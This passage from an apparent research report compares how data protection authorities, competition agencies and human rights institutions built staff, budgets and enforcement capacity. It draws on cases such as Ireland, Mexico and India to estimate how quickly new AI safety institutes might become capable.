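Evidence on timing is equally limited. The five years in Cole and Ramirez's study is the delay before recorded abuse falls, and an institution could have become competent well before that, or not at all. Peru's ombudsman was busy within four years of its legal founding. Senegal's commission still needed better funding and premises fourteen years after losing its A status.

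A researcher could get better evidence from existing records. GANHRI publishes its subcommittee's reports and reviews institutions with A status every five years, so the reports should show roughly when each of these institutions filled its posts and began to resolve complaints. Institutions with B status are reviewed again only when they reapply, which can take much longer, and some institutions have never applied. To include the weaker institutions, the researcher would need other records, such as the institutions' own annual reports.

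## Data protection authorities

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and most countries now have one. A specialised authority usually enforces the law by handling complaints, inspecting organisations and punishing those that misuse personal data. Many of these authorities have answered detailed surveys about their staff and budgets, so their capacity is easier to study than that of environmental ministries. But an authority that wants a bigger budget has a reason to slant its answers.

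### Laws and authorities

The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 109 countries with data privacy laws in early 2015 and 172 by March 2025 (*172 countries with data privacy laws*). Since 2020, an average of 5.4 countries a year have passed their first such law, compared with 3.3 a year over the whole period since 1973. The spread must slow soon because few countries remain without one. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf already considers revisions of existing laws more important than new ones.

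Other counts differ somewhat. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* reports data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, which must include many territories as well as countries.

Counting authorities is harder. *Global Data Privacy 2021* (Greenleaf, 2021) gives the best breakdown, from a time when 145 countries had a law. Twelve of those laws did not provide for a specialised authority, and 120 authorities existed. The other 13 countries had laws providing for an authority that did not yet exist, about 10% of the 133 countries whose laws provided for one. If 83% of countries with a law had an authority today, as in 2021 (120 of 145), there would be about 142 authorities. The true number may be lower because countries with new laws have had less time to set one up.

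An authority can exist in this sense without doing much. According to the key to a later edition of Greenleaf's tables, from Privacy Laws & Business (2024), a country's authority is listed by name, as "Not yet appointed" or as "None". A commissioner with two assistants is therefore listed in the same way as the French authority. Greenleaf takes it as a good sign that 105 of the 120 had joined an international network of authorities. Membership does suggest that someone was handling an authority's correspondence, but world polity theory would also expect an authority founded for show to join, since joining takes little effort and looks respectable.

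### From the law to the first fine

The first fine is a useful milestone because an authority needs an investigated case and a decision it can defend before it can issue one. Three countries with recent laws reached it at very different speeds:

| Country | Law signed | Authority's leaders take office | First fine | Law to leaders | Law to first fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | November 2013 | December 2016 | July 2023 | 37 months | 116 months |
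| Brazil | August 2018 | November 2020 | July 2023 | 27 months | 59 months |
| Kenya | November 2019 | November 2020 | December 2022 | 12 months | 37 months |

Much of the South African delay was legal. The members of its Information Regulator had been in office for over three and a half years when the main provisions of the law they oversaw took effect in July 2020, and organisations then had a year to comply. Brazil's president vetoed the articles that would have created an authority, then created one by decree four months later. The authority could issue fines from August 2021.

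Once they could enforce the law, the authorities took a similar time to issue a fine. South Africa's took 24 months from the end of the grace period, Brazil's took 23 months from the start of its power to fine, and Kenya's took 25 months after its first commissioner took office. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that legal delay explains most of the difference between 37 and 116 months. Most AI safety institutes began without a statute, so they can avoid that delay, but they still have to hire people and learn the work.

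A first fine can also be a very modest achievement. Brazil's authority first fined a small telemarketing company 14,400 reais, a few thousand dollars. South Africa's first fined the national justice department 5 million rand for failing to carry out the regulator's orders after a ransomware attack. Fining a government department is probably stronger evidence of an authority's independence than fining a small firm.

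India is at an earlier stage. Its president signed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the government didn't issue the implementing rules until November 2025. The rules formally established a Data Protection Board, but most of the duties it will enforce don't apply until May 2027, almost four years after the law. Simpson also mentions new agencies in Ecuador and Indonesia, whose laws date from 2021 and 2022.

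### Pressure from the EU on other countries

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a European company can send personal data freely to a country whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. Without such a decision, companies generally need their own safeguards, such as standard contract clauses, which take time and legal fees to arrange. Before deciding, the Commission must consider whether the country has an independent authority that functions effectively and has adequate enforcement powers. It must review each decision at least every four years.

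An adequacy decision is worth money to a country. The Commission looks at more than the text of the country's law, and it keeps checking after granting the decision.

The GDPR's effect on other countries' statutes is easy to find. According to CEPA, a think tank that tracks the spread of European rules, countries adopt them partly because they share Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing with Europe. Albania's parliament stated that its December 2024 law was in line with the GDPR. Greenleaf's *Now 157 Countries* reviewed twelve new laws from 2021 and early 2022 and found that the GDPR had substantially influenced most of them.

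There is less evidence that adequacy decisions produce working authorities. The strongest example is South Korea, whose talks with the European Commission stalled because its data protection commission lacked independent enforcement powers. A legal reform in 2020 made the Korean commission a central government agency and gave it powers that ministries had held. The adequacy decision followed in December 2021. The EU was only partly responsible for the reform, which also had other supporters, including Korean companies that wanted clearer rules for using data.

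The test has not always been demanding. The Commission recognised Argentina's protection as adequate in 2003, when the country's authority was an office inside the justice ministry. An independent agency took over only in 2017. The head of the Argentine authority from 2016 to 2020 later introduced a report by Internews (2022), an organisation that supports independent media, on the problems such authorities face. These include independence, funding and technical expertise.

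The European Commission has recognised data protection as adequate in fewer than twenty countries and territories, while well over a hundred have data protection laws. Most governments that copied the European law have therefore never had their authority inspected by the Commission. Hope of a future adequacy decision can explain why they passed a statute, but it gives them little reason to hire staff until the Commission starts assessing them.

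### Staff and budgets

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Navigating the global data privacy landscape* (2024) has the broadest figures. The Assembly is the authorities' worldwide association, and 78 of its 137 members answered its questions about 2022. Most of them were European. The share with each number of full-time staff changed as follows from the previous census:

| Full-time staff | 2020 census (70 authorities) | 2023 census (78 authorities) |
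|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 14% | 7.6% |
| 10 to 49 | 39% | 34.6% |
| 50 to 99 | 20% | 21.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 19% | 25.6% |
| 250 or more | 9% | 10.2% |

Authorities in the 2023 census had an average of 124 staff, but a few very large ones raise that average, and the median is between 50 and 99. About 31% had annual budgets of less than a million dollars and another 28% had between one and five million, though some of these budgets also cover other work, such as freedom of information.

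Formal powers were much more evenly distributed than money. About 94% of the authorities could compel organisations to hand over information, but 23 of the 78 accepted fewer than 50 cases for investigation in the year. The Global Privacy Assembly warns that authorities interpret "investigate" differently, and a small country may have few cases.

Article 52(4) of the GDPR requires each EU member state to provide its data protection authorities with the "human, technical and financial resources, premises and infrastructure necessary" to do their jobs. It does not specify a number of staff or a share of the budget, so a finance minister and the authority's commissioner can disagree about whether the state has complied.

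In its first evaluation of the GDPR, in 2020, the European Commission found that the authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had together gained 42% more staff and a 49% larger budget. But the GDPR requires authorities to handle every complaint, and the number of complaints grew quickly, with one official describing an 80% increase in two years.

*GDPR in practice* (2024), by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), is the most detailed study of the consequences. FRA conducted 70 interviews across the 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, it spoke separately to the head, an official in charge of cooperation and an official in charge of complaints or investigations. It promised the officials confidentiality and did not check their answers.

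Officials in only six countries thought their authority had the staff it needed. In surveys by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, 24 authorities said they were understaffed in 2022 and 23 said so in 2023. Twenty considered their funding insufficient in 2023. Many authorities dealt with complaints first and gave up other work, including investigations they would have started themselves. Authorities in two countries couldn't afford to investigate outside the capital.

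Almost any public body will say it needs more money, so these answers need some outside support. The EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022) describes an audit that provides it. Lithuania's justice ministry, which has little reason to exaggerate the needs of a body that its own government has to fund, concluded in 2021 that the country's main data protection authority needed 32 more posts. The authority got 14. If its 52 employees in 2022 included those 14, it had started with 38, and the audit had called for an increase of 84%.

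Some authorities also had fewer staff than planned. Italian law provided for 200 posts in 2022, but the authority had only 139 employees. The Dutch authority had 167 and was supposed to reach 212 by the end of that year. The EDPB's charts show approved posts, so they include Italy's 61 vacancies.

Some evidence also counts against the officials' complaints. At two authorities, legal officers told FRA they lacked the resources to start certain investigations, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. Denmark's authority cut its processing time from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022 by mapping its procedures and removing unnecessary steps. Bad organisation may well explain some of the shortage at other authorities.

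FRA found that data protection authorities had inadequate resources in 2010 and 2014, before the GDPR applied. Article 52 of the GDPR probably helped authorities win larger budgets, since they could cite it in negotiations, but it did not make governments match resources to the new duties. AI safety institutes without a similar provision would have less to cite in their own budget negotiations.

### The shortage of technical specialists

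Data protection authorities need people who can examine a database, trace how an app uses a phone's location or assess a plan to move government records to the cloud. This technical work is the part of their job most like testing AI models, and they find it the hardest to staff. Officials in almost ten countries told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) that they had too few information technology experts, and one authority had only two.

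Low pay is the main reason these authorities lack specialists. At least eight reported that specialists they had trained left for private companies. Several have to recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. One official complained that the authority could not pay specialists more, although some other public agencies in the same country could, so the low salaries were a choice in that country at least.

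How long specialists stay at an authority matters as much as how many it hires. If it recruits four a year and each stays for three and a half years, their number will eventually level off at about 14. If each needs a year of training, only about ten will be fully useful at any time. If better pay kept them for seven years, the authority would eventually have 28 specialists, 24 of them trained, with the same recruitment.

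Three and a half years is a realistic time for staff to stay. One official told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that recruits without experience, especially lawyers, often left after three or four years. Estonia's authority, which had only 16 filled posts in 2022, reported staff turnover above 30% over the previous two years. If that is an annual rate, the average employee stayed for about three years.

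An AI safety institute would suffer more from the same turnover. Most complaints to a data protection authority concern ordinary matters, such as a shop that won't delete a customer's address. A lawyer can handle these without a computer scientist, but almost all model testing needs technical staff. The companies whose models the institute tests also want to hire those staff, which creates conflicts of interest. One official already saw this problem in data protection, where specialists without links to somebody in the field were hard to find.

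AI safety institutes have one advantage over data protection authorities because they can choose what to work on. An authority can't turn away complaints so that its two experts can spend a year on something interesting. The chance to do that kind of work may persuade some people to accept a lower salary at an institute.

### Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the clearest example of growth around a legal change. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok have theirs in Ireland, so a small national office became the lead regulator of much of the technology industry. These are the commission's own figures, some of them rounded:

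| Year | Budget (€ million) | Staff at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.9 | about 30 |
| 2017 | 7.5 | 85 |
| 2018 | 11.7 | 110 |
| 2019 | 15.2 | 140 |
| 2020 | 16.9 | 145 |
| 2022 | 23.2 | about 195 |

The budget grew about twelvefold in eight years and the staff more than sixfold. The GDPR was probably the largest cause of the growth, but not the only one. The budget had almost quadrupled by 2017, the year before the regulation applied. The EU had adopted it in 2016, so the Irish government was expecting it, but the government was also under pressure for other reasons. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had led to complaints against Facebook, which drew attention to the tiny office that supervised the company.

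Critics thought enforcement had not kept up with funding. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The European Parliament called on the European Commission to start legal proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission replied that its critics ignored the many complaints it had settled without a formal decision. It also argued that large cases need careful work to survive in court.

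Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020, 31 months after the GDPR began to apply. This was its first fine against a large technology company in a cross-border case. It has since issued much larger ones, and the total value of its fines is now the highest of any data protection authority in Europe.

That total makes the commission look stricter than it was. In the WhatsApp case it proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Other countries' authorities objected, the EDPB ruled against the Irish draft, and the final fine in September 2021 was €225 million. In May 2023 the commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring data to the United States, though its own draft had contained no fine.

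Both sides of the dispute can be partly right. The Irish commission's capacity did grow, since its staff investigated these companies and wrote decisions detailed enough to support very large penalties, which an office of thirty people could hardly have done. A count of staff can't settle whether the commission was too lenient in using that capacity. Supervision by other authorities was evidently important, and an AI safety institute that tests a company's models under a confidential agreement may have nobody in a similar position to correct it.

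### Mexico

Mexico's government abolished its data protection authority even though the authority had legal independence and an international reputation. It began in 2003 as a federal institute for access to government information. It gained responsibility for personal data held by companies in 2010, and a constitutional reform made it autonomous in 2014. In 2021 its president became chair of the Global Privacy Assembly.

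The institute's decline began in 2023, when the Senate failed to fill empty seats on its board. That left four of seven commissioners, one fewer than the law required for a meeting. The board could not take formal decisions for several months, until the Supreme Court allowed the four to meet. In December 2024 a constitutional reform abolished the institute along with several other autonomous bodies, including the competition authority. New laws that took effect in March 2025 gave the institute's data protection work to a ministry for anti-corruption and good governance.

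Mexico's government presented the abolition as a way to save money and remove duplication, and the authority's duties still exist. But a ministry that answers to the president now supervises how the rest of the president's government handles personal data. Mexico still has a data privacy law, so the abolition doesn't change the number of countries with such laws.

Constitutional status made the institute harder to abolish than an ordinary agency, but only until the governing coalition had the votes to change the constitution. The seats left empty in 2023 were an earlier sign of trouble than anything in the law. The vacancies also stopped the institute's work for months, without political damage comparable to that of abolishing it.

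### How many became capable

In 2021, 120 of the 133 countries that had promised a data protection authority had one (90%). In 2022 and 2023, officials in six of the 27 EU countries (22%) thought their authority had enough staff. These figures come close to measuring the share of authorities that gained working capacity, but neither Greenleaf's counts nor the surveys give that share or the usual time it took.

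The gap between 90% and 22% comes mostly from different definitions. An authority with a commissioner and a website meets the looser one, while authorities that close thousands of cases a year miss the stricter one because they can't also do everything else the GDPR requires. A sensible threshold for a forecast, such as regularly completing investigations with its own staff, would probably give a share between the two, but nobody seems to have measured it. The worldwide share could be lower than the EU's, because EU countries are mostly rich and legally obliged to fund their authorities.

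South Africa, Brazil and Kenya took one to three years to put leaders in office and three to ten years to issue a first fine. This comparison covers only authorities that have issued a fine. Those that never have would lengthen the average or have no end date to include.

About ten of the 70 authorities that answered the Global Privacy Assembly's 2020 census had fewer than ten staff, compared with six of the 78 that answered in 2023. Some small authorities may have grown, or they may have stopped answering, since the two groups of respondents were different. Comparing each authority's replies across the two censuses would show which happened, at least for those ten.

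## Competition agencies

Canada passed the first modern competition law in 1889 and the United States followed a year later, but most countries did without one for another century. These laws usually forbid cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices, and bar dominant companies from abusing their position. Many also allow an agency to block mergers. A competition agency therefore faces some of the richest companies in its country, and it competes for lawyers and economists with the firms that defend those companies.

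### How the laws spread

*Competition Law Gone Global* (Bradford, Chilton and colleagues, 2018) counts 13 countries that adopted competition laws between 1900 and the end of the Second World War, 28 during the cold war and 78 between 1990 and 2010. By 2010, 129 countries and six regional organisations, including the EU, had a competition law.

Counting Canada and the United States, about 43 countries had competition laws before 1990. *Lifecycles of Competition Systems* (Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos, 2016) puts the number in the late 1980s at roughly thirty, while a preview of the same research, also from 2016, puts it at fewer than 15. Depending on the starting figure, the number of competition laws has tripled, quadrupled or grown more than eightfold since then. The estimates probably differ in how they treat old laws that hardly anyone enforced.

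The number of new laws per year is a safer measure. Bradford and colleagues counted just under four a year from 1990 to 2010, close to the rate for human rights institutions. AI safety institutes have spread about as fast, with roughly a dozen in three years.

### Trade deals, EU accession and loans

Competition law generally reached poor countries as part of a package of market reforms after the Soviet economic model collapsed, according to *Competition Policy in Emerging Economies*, a summary from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. Indonesia, for example, promised a competition law to the International Monetary Fund in 1998, passed it in 1999 and opened a commission in 2000.

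Trade agreements had a similar effect. Mexico passed its law in December 1992, the month it signed the North American Free Trade Agreement, which required members to have rules against anticompetitive conduct. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations committed its members to adopt competition laws by the end of 2015, and Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos credit this commitment with the new competition systems in Myanmar and the Philippines. Cambodia missed the deadline by almost six years.

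Countries that wanted to join the EU had to pass a competition law and show that they enforced it, and officials in Brussels kept checking. Poland's agency became one of the most respected in the region, with substantial and prolonged help from the EU and the United States.

In the 1990s, Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos write, other donors often measured their success by the number of new laws, whether or not anyone could enforce them. Foreign advisers expected the political will for reform to disappear quickly, so they put everything from the American and European statutes into the first law. A new agency could then be responsible for policing cartels, dominant companies and mergers before it had hired an economist.

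In *Antitrust Enforcement in Developing Countries* (2022), the legal scholar Dina Waked collected the budgets and staff numbers of antitrust agencies in 40 developing countries up to 2009 and concluded that most could enforce their laws, though with varying intensity. For *Do Developing Countries Enforce Their Antitrust Laws?*, she assembled 20 measures of enforcement in 50 countries, over ten years on average, and found that enforcement tended to increase. She argues that this rules out the idea that developing countries adopted antitrust laws only to please donors and secure trade deals.

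Her data are good evidence against the claim that these agencies did nothing. They are weaker evidence of why governments founded them, because an agency founded to please a lender could still start working later. SIEPR, by contrast, describes enforcement bureaucracies in the same kind of country as typically understaffed, where they exist at all. Both accounts can be right, since an understaffed agency can still close more cases each year.

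### Staff, budgets and cases

Bradford and colleagues built two datasets. For the first, they coded 700 laws from 131 jurisdictions, spanning the beginnings of competition law to 2010. The second covers the resources and activities of agencies in 100 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2010, and draws on public records and answers from the agencies.

By 2010, 116 of the 135 jurisdictions with a competition law (86%) had a dedicated agency. The enforcement data are missing for at least 16 of those 116 agencies, which are probably weaker than average. Burundi, the Central African Republic and Laos are among the countries that appear only in the dataset of laws, although some of these may have had no agency to survey.

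The median agency had 62 staff in 2000 and 56 in 2010, but the number of jurisdictions with any data rose from 63 to 97 in the same years, so the median could have fallen even if every existing agency grew. Suppose three agencies have 40, 62 and 200 staff. Over the next decade each grows by about a tenth, to 44, 68 and 220, and two new agencies open with 15 and 30. The median falls from 62 to 44. To see how agencies change after founding, researchers would have to follow the same agencies from year to year and compare them at the same age. Bradford and colleagues published the data for this but did not do it in their paper.

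Budgets varied widely. The median in 2010 was $3.3 million, while the two American agencies together had $288 million. China's three agencies, founded in 2008, already had a combined $220 million. Yet according to Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos, the Chinese unit that reviewed mergers started with 20 people, half of them support staff, and later grew to about 40. The $220 million may include work that had little to do with competition.

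The gap between law and enforcement is easiest to see in the number of cases against dominant companies. In 2010, 98% of jurisdictions with a competition law allowed fines and 35% allowed prison sentences. These are the numbers of dominance investigations that ended in a fine or other remedy that year, from Bradford and colleagues:

| Jurisdiction | Dominance investigations closed with a remedy, 2010 |
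|---|---|
| Russia | 1,453 |
| Kazakhstan | 49 |
| European Commission | 4 |
| United States | 2 |
| South Africa | 2 |
| Brazil | 1 |
| China | 0 |
| India | 0 |

Case counts do not reliably measure how capable an agency is. Russia accounted for 89% of the recorded world total, and its officials explained that they used competition law to control prices and handled many small cases. Ireland's agency reported a surprisingly high number of investigations because it counted every complaint as one. A count of zero could mean that an agency was incapable, that it was only two years old or that companies were obeying the law. Bradford and colleagues do not test whether stricter laws lead to more enforcement, and these counts are too inconsistent to test it well.

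More recent figures show growth on average. In the 69 jurisdictions covered by OECD (2025), budgets rose by 4.7% after inflation in 2023 and staff by 3.1%, but 25 of the jurisdictions, more than a third, cut their budgets in real terms. The OECD's latest edition, *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights*, again describes a general rise in budgets and staff between 2015 and 2023. The 69 jurisdictions are about half of those with a competition law, and the other half probably includes most of the agencies that barely function.

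### Copied laws in small and poor economies

A competition law that works in the United States can harm a small country. In 2003 the legal scholar Michal Gal argued that small economies need a competition policy designed for their own markets. Suppose an island uses a million tonnes of cement a year and an efficient plant makes 500,000. The island has room for two efficient producers. If it has four small ones and copies a rule against mergers that leave only a few competitors, the rule will keep all four plants small and cement expensive. Officials would need to understand the cement industry to know when to make an exception, and a new agency may not employ anyone who does.

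ProMarket's *Why Competition Law Is So Important for Developing Countries* (2020) lists further differences, including corruption, large informal sectors and powerful business groups. It recommends that each country choose its own adaptations, since few have all these problems. Limited enforcement capacity is a reason to adapt the law, because judging the effects of a business practice case by case takes more expertise than applying a simple rule.

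Agencies in developing countries may also have more to do than those in rich ones. Waked's *Antitrust Goals in Developing Countries* (2015) discusses aims ranging from economic efficiency to protecting small businesses and eradicating poverty. An agency with all of these goals needs more capacity, and its staff can't easily tell which case to take first.

Local opposition can hold an agency back even if the law suits the country. *Competition Politics*, a study of the developing world, found that democracies were more likely to reform competition policy, and that where business insiders were well organised, reform was slower and agencies were less effective. The companies with the most to lose from competition often have the best access to ministers.

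Some small countries do enforce actively, though. Bradford and colleagues found Iceland, Namibia and Bulgaria among the most active enforcers in some categories. They suggest that a few companies often dominate small markets, which gives agencies there more to do, and that regulators in larger economies won't do this work for them.

### Three life cycles

William Kovacic, a former chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, and the lawyer Marianela Lopez-Galdos tried to describe how new competition systems develop. They drew on a database of 130 systems, international reviews and interviews, and at least one of them had visited 39 jurisdictions with recent laws. Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos distinguish three life cycles:

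| Life cycle | Examples | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Early rise, then decline | Venezuela, Argentina, Peru, Ukraine, Egypt | A gifted first leader leaves, a new government changes course, or a political crisis |
| Flat line | Paraguay, Dominican Republic, Thailand | No money, no political support, or a missing official or rule without which the agency can't act |
| Upward, with setbacks | Steep: Brazil, Singapore, South Africa. Gradual: Barbados, Chile, Indonesia, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico | Repeated improvements in funding, staff and powers |

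Nine of these 17 systems (53%) rose, but this is not a base rate because Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos picked the examples to illustrate the patterns. Agencies with no staff may also be underrepresented, because they are less likely to receive visitors or send anyone to a conference.

Early impressions of Latin America's new competition agencies were a poor guide to their later success. In the mid-1990s the agencies of Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Venezuela seemed the most promising, while those of Chile and Mexico developed slowly. Twenty years later, only Brazil's had kept its full reputation, and Chile's and Mexico's had matched it. A ranking of the six after five years would have been mostly wrong. Six cases from one region are limited evidence, but AI safety institutes are even younger than those agencies were at that point, so early impressions of them may also be unreliable.

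Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos think it takes 20 to 25 years to tell whether a competition system is firmly established. Much of that time goes to litigation, because companies challenge each power the first time an agency uses it. Most agencies spend at least a decade defending themselves in court. In Mexico, judges routinely blocked the agency over procedural errors during its first ten years. An AI safety institute that relies on voluntary testing would avoid most of this litigation, so 20 to 25 years may be too long to wait before judging it. Other reasons for waiting apply to both kinds of agency, such as the need to see whether they survive several changes of leadership and at least one political crisis.

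Even then, success is not permanent. Poland's agency celebrated its achievements on its twentieth anniversary in 2012, but the government dismissed its chair in 2014 and her successor about two years later. In Ukraine, war and economic crisis led to a 70% cut in the agency's budget, and most of its officials had to take half-time leave.

### What made some agencies grow

Merger control gives an agency a steady supply of work. Under compulsory notification, companies report large mergers and wait for permission, so the agency has cases even if nobody complains and its leaders start none themselves. About seventy jurisdictions had compulsory notification in 2016. Businesses that need a quick answer to close a deal also have a reason to want the agency adequately staffed, which few would otherwise want.

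Merger notification can bring in money too. Suppose an agency with the median budget of $3.3 million receives 50 notifications a year and charges $20,000 for each. The fees come to $1 million, or 30% of its budget. If a recession cuts mergers by 40%, the agency loses $400,000, about an eighth of its budget, unless the government makes up the difference. Fees help an agency only if it can keep them, as India's commission can. The commission's fines go to the treasury, so it has no financial reason to punish companies.

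A competition agency may receive work before it has the staff to do it. Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos write that every jurisdiction with compulsory merger notification underestimated the burden. Filings swamped the Philippine agency from the day its law took effect. COMESA, a regional organisation in eastern and southern Africa, required companies to report even fairly small mergers, which raised its income but strained its few reviewers. The OECD's latest edition reports that merger control has increased, especially since the pandemic, so agencies with such a system have probably had more work and more income. AI safety institutes have no equivalent as long as developers can decide whether to submit a model for testing.

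A good first leader can build an agency quickly. Beatriz Boza recruited exceptional managers to Peru's competition agency, Indecopi, which had an international reputation within five years. She left when President Fujimori fell, and the government later narrowed the agency's powers. Peru's ombudsman's office, which opened under the same president, kept growing after his fall, perhaps partly because it had helped so many people with complaints. Singapore's competition agency depended less on one person. It drew on a well-paid civil service with high standards and hired senior staff from countries with long experience of competition law.

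The choice of early cases also matters. An agency has to win a few to be taken seriously, but a large case that collapses in court can damage it for years. Mexico's agency waited until well into its second decade to take on Telmex, billionaire Carlos Slim's telephone company. The case achieved only some of its aims but helped improve the industry. Pakistan's reformed agency challenged several major industries almost at once. Observers admired its courage at first, but the companies then tied it up in litigation it didn't have the staff to handle.

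Foreign experts can also strengthen an agency's case for more money or powers. The OECD and the UN's trade and development body publish peer reviews, in which outsiders assess a country's competition system and recommend changes. Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos believe these reviews have helped inactive agencies recover, and mention Armenia as a promising case. Kovacic co-wrote the Armenian review and two others, so he isn't a neutral judge of their value. Governments that volunteer for a review may also have already decided to reform.

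### India and the Dominican Republic

India's Parliament passed a new competition law in December 2002 to replace a regime that had achieved little. The government set up the Competition Commission in 2003, but a lawyer challenged the rules for appointing its chair, arguing that a body with judicial powers needed a judge at its head. Parliament amended the law in 2007 and created a separate appeal tribunal. The commission could not enforce the rules on cartels and dominance until May 2009, more than six years after Parliament had passed them, and it began to review mergers in June 2011.

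Two months later it imposed its first major fine, ordering the property company DLF to pay 6.3 billion rupees, then about $140 million. In 2012 it fined a group of cement companies ten times as much. The appeal tribunal set the cement decision aside in 2015 because the chair had signed it without hearing the companies' arguments, and the commission had to hold a new hearing before imposing the fines again. Since then it has fined Google three times, and it has reviewed more than a thousand mergers.

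By 2008, India's competition commission had existed for five years without deciding a single case because of a specific legal dispute, which the government was trying to resolve. The commission later grew, but when its chair retired in October 2022, it had too few members left to make decisions, and merger approvals stopped for several months.

The Dominican Republic passed its competition law in January 2008, shortly after negotiations ended on a trade agreement that required Caribbean countries to have competition laws and authorities. The agency trained staff and educated the public, but it could not open an enforcement case without the approval of an executive director, and that post was vacant. Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos found it still vacant five years after the agency's creation. In September 2016 the Chamber of Deputies dismissed the agency's president, reportedly because businesses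 objected to her public criticism and reports. An executive director took office in January 2017, nine years after the law passed.

Both agencies spent years unable to use their main powers, so an observer could not have predicted from this alone which one would grow. The difference was that India's government went back to Parliament for an amendment, while the Dominican government left its agency without a director, even though appointing one would have solved the problem. The Dominican law also had no merger control, so companies had no transactions awaiting the agency's approval and little reason to press for an appointment.

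### The replacement of Mexico's authority

Mexico's competition commission was a standard example of slow success. It opened in 1993, spent a decade losing procedural arguments in court and gradually gained money and powers. A constitutional reform replaced it with an autonomous commission in 2013. The change weakened the new commission at first, since 17 of the 18 most senior managers left in 2015.

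Under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Mexico's new competition commission had only four of its seven members for long periods because he did not nominate replacements. The Supreme Court ordered him to do so in 2022. In December 2024, his successor's coalition abolished the commission and the country's independent data protection authority in the same constitutional reform.

Competition enforcement fared better than data protection. Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada requires each country to maintain a competition authority, and legislators changed the reform to provide for a new one. A law of July 2025 created the National Antimonopoly Commission, which belongs to the economy ministry's sector but is supposed to decide independently. It has five members instead of seven, can impose higher maximum fines, and must review smaller mergers than before. It began work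 in October 2025 under the last head of the old commission.

The new body has stronger formal powers than the old one. It is also closer to the government, which may matter most when it investigates a state company or a firm with ties to the cabinet. The trade agreement seems to have saved the agency, but it could not guarantee the old commission's constitutional autonomy. A year is too short to tell how much has changed in practice, especially since the same person is in charge.

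### Whether ratings measure capacity or reputation

Several organisations rate competition agencies every year. The trade publication Global Competition Review gives most weight to activity, such as the number of cases an agency brings, which seems to favour busy agencies over careful ones. Bradford and colleagues found that the Review's data were often unreliable and covered few countries outside the OECD. The World Economic Forum asks business executives how effective competition policy is in their country, but many of them have probably never dealt with the agency.

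*Do Developing Countries Enforce Their Antitrust Laws?* finds that many commonly used ratings are not associated with how much agencies enforced the law. This suggests that the ratings partly measure reputation, or a general impression of the country. But the enforcement figures could also be at fault. For example, ranking countries by their number of dominance cases would have put Russia far ahead of all others in 2010.

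The life cycles have a milder version of the same problem, because Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos rely partly on interviews. They admit that officials flatter themselves and that lawyers complain about agencies that have ruled against their clients. They tried to check opinions against observable facts, but their statement that Brazil's system kept its "full luster" still describes a reputation.

Sudden losses of staff would allow a better test of whether expert ratings measure an agency's capacity. Mexico's competition commission lost nearly all its senior managers in 2015, which must have reduced its capacity for a time. If experts rated it as highly in 2016 as in 2014, their ratings were following its reputation. Twenty such cases would show how well ratings measure capacity, though one would prove little. Until someone runs this test, a count of experienced staff is better evidence of capacity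 than a star rating.

### How many succeeded and how long it took

No figure seems to exist for the share of competition agencies that gained working capacity. The closest is Waked's conclusion that "most" of 40 developing countries could enforce their competition laws. But she inferred this from budgets and staff, and agencies that left no records are the most likely to have failed.

How long agencies took to build capacity is clearer for particular tasks. Kenya's agency carried out its first unannounced inspection of a company shortly after its fifth anniversary, and Serbia's did so in its tenth year. India's commission imposed its first major fine almost nine years after its law was passed, but for more than six of those years it had no power to impose fines. Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos suggest that lasting success takes 20 to 25 years, but many agencies were doing competent work long before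 that.

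## Paths of development and how common they are

Nobody seems to have measured how many agencies of any of the four kinds became capable. Even for competition agencies, the best documented of the four, Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos found relatively little comparative work on how these agencies evolve. Some published records allow a rough calculation, but only for outcomes that two researchers would classify the same way.

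### Four paths

A single working threshold defines the paths. An agency passes it if, in two consecutive years, it fills at least half the posts that its founding plan or an independent estimate called for, and completes its main task, such as inspecting factories or testing models, with its own staff. Half is arbitrary, and requiring two years prevents a single good year from counting.

Ten years after its legal founding, an agency that started weak has followed one of these paths:

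- Lasting shell: it has never passed the threshold.
- Growth after a trigger: it has passed the threshold, and its filled posts at least doubled within three years of a datable event, such as a new law or a scandal.
- Slow growth: it has passed the threshold without such a jump.
- Reversal: it passed the threshold, but later fell below it for two consecutive years or was abolished.

Reversal can follow either kind of growth, so a researcher should record how an agency grew as well as how it declined. Agencies that pass the threshold almost immediately, as China's well-funded competition agencies may have done, don't belong in a reference class of agencies that started weak.

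Waiting ten years before judging an agency avoids some bad mistakes. India's competition commission had decided no cases five years after its founding and would have seemed to exist only on paper, but within nine years it was imposing large fines.

Triggers are harder to classify. The staff of Ireland's Data Protection Commission nearly tripled in the three years to the end of 2017, after the Snowden disclosures. It then less than doubled, from 85 to 145, by the end of 2020, although the GDPR seems the obvious trigger for the commission's growth. A researcher who chooses the trigger after seeing the staff numbers will nearly always find one that fits, so the list of acceptable triggers has to be written first.

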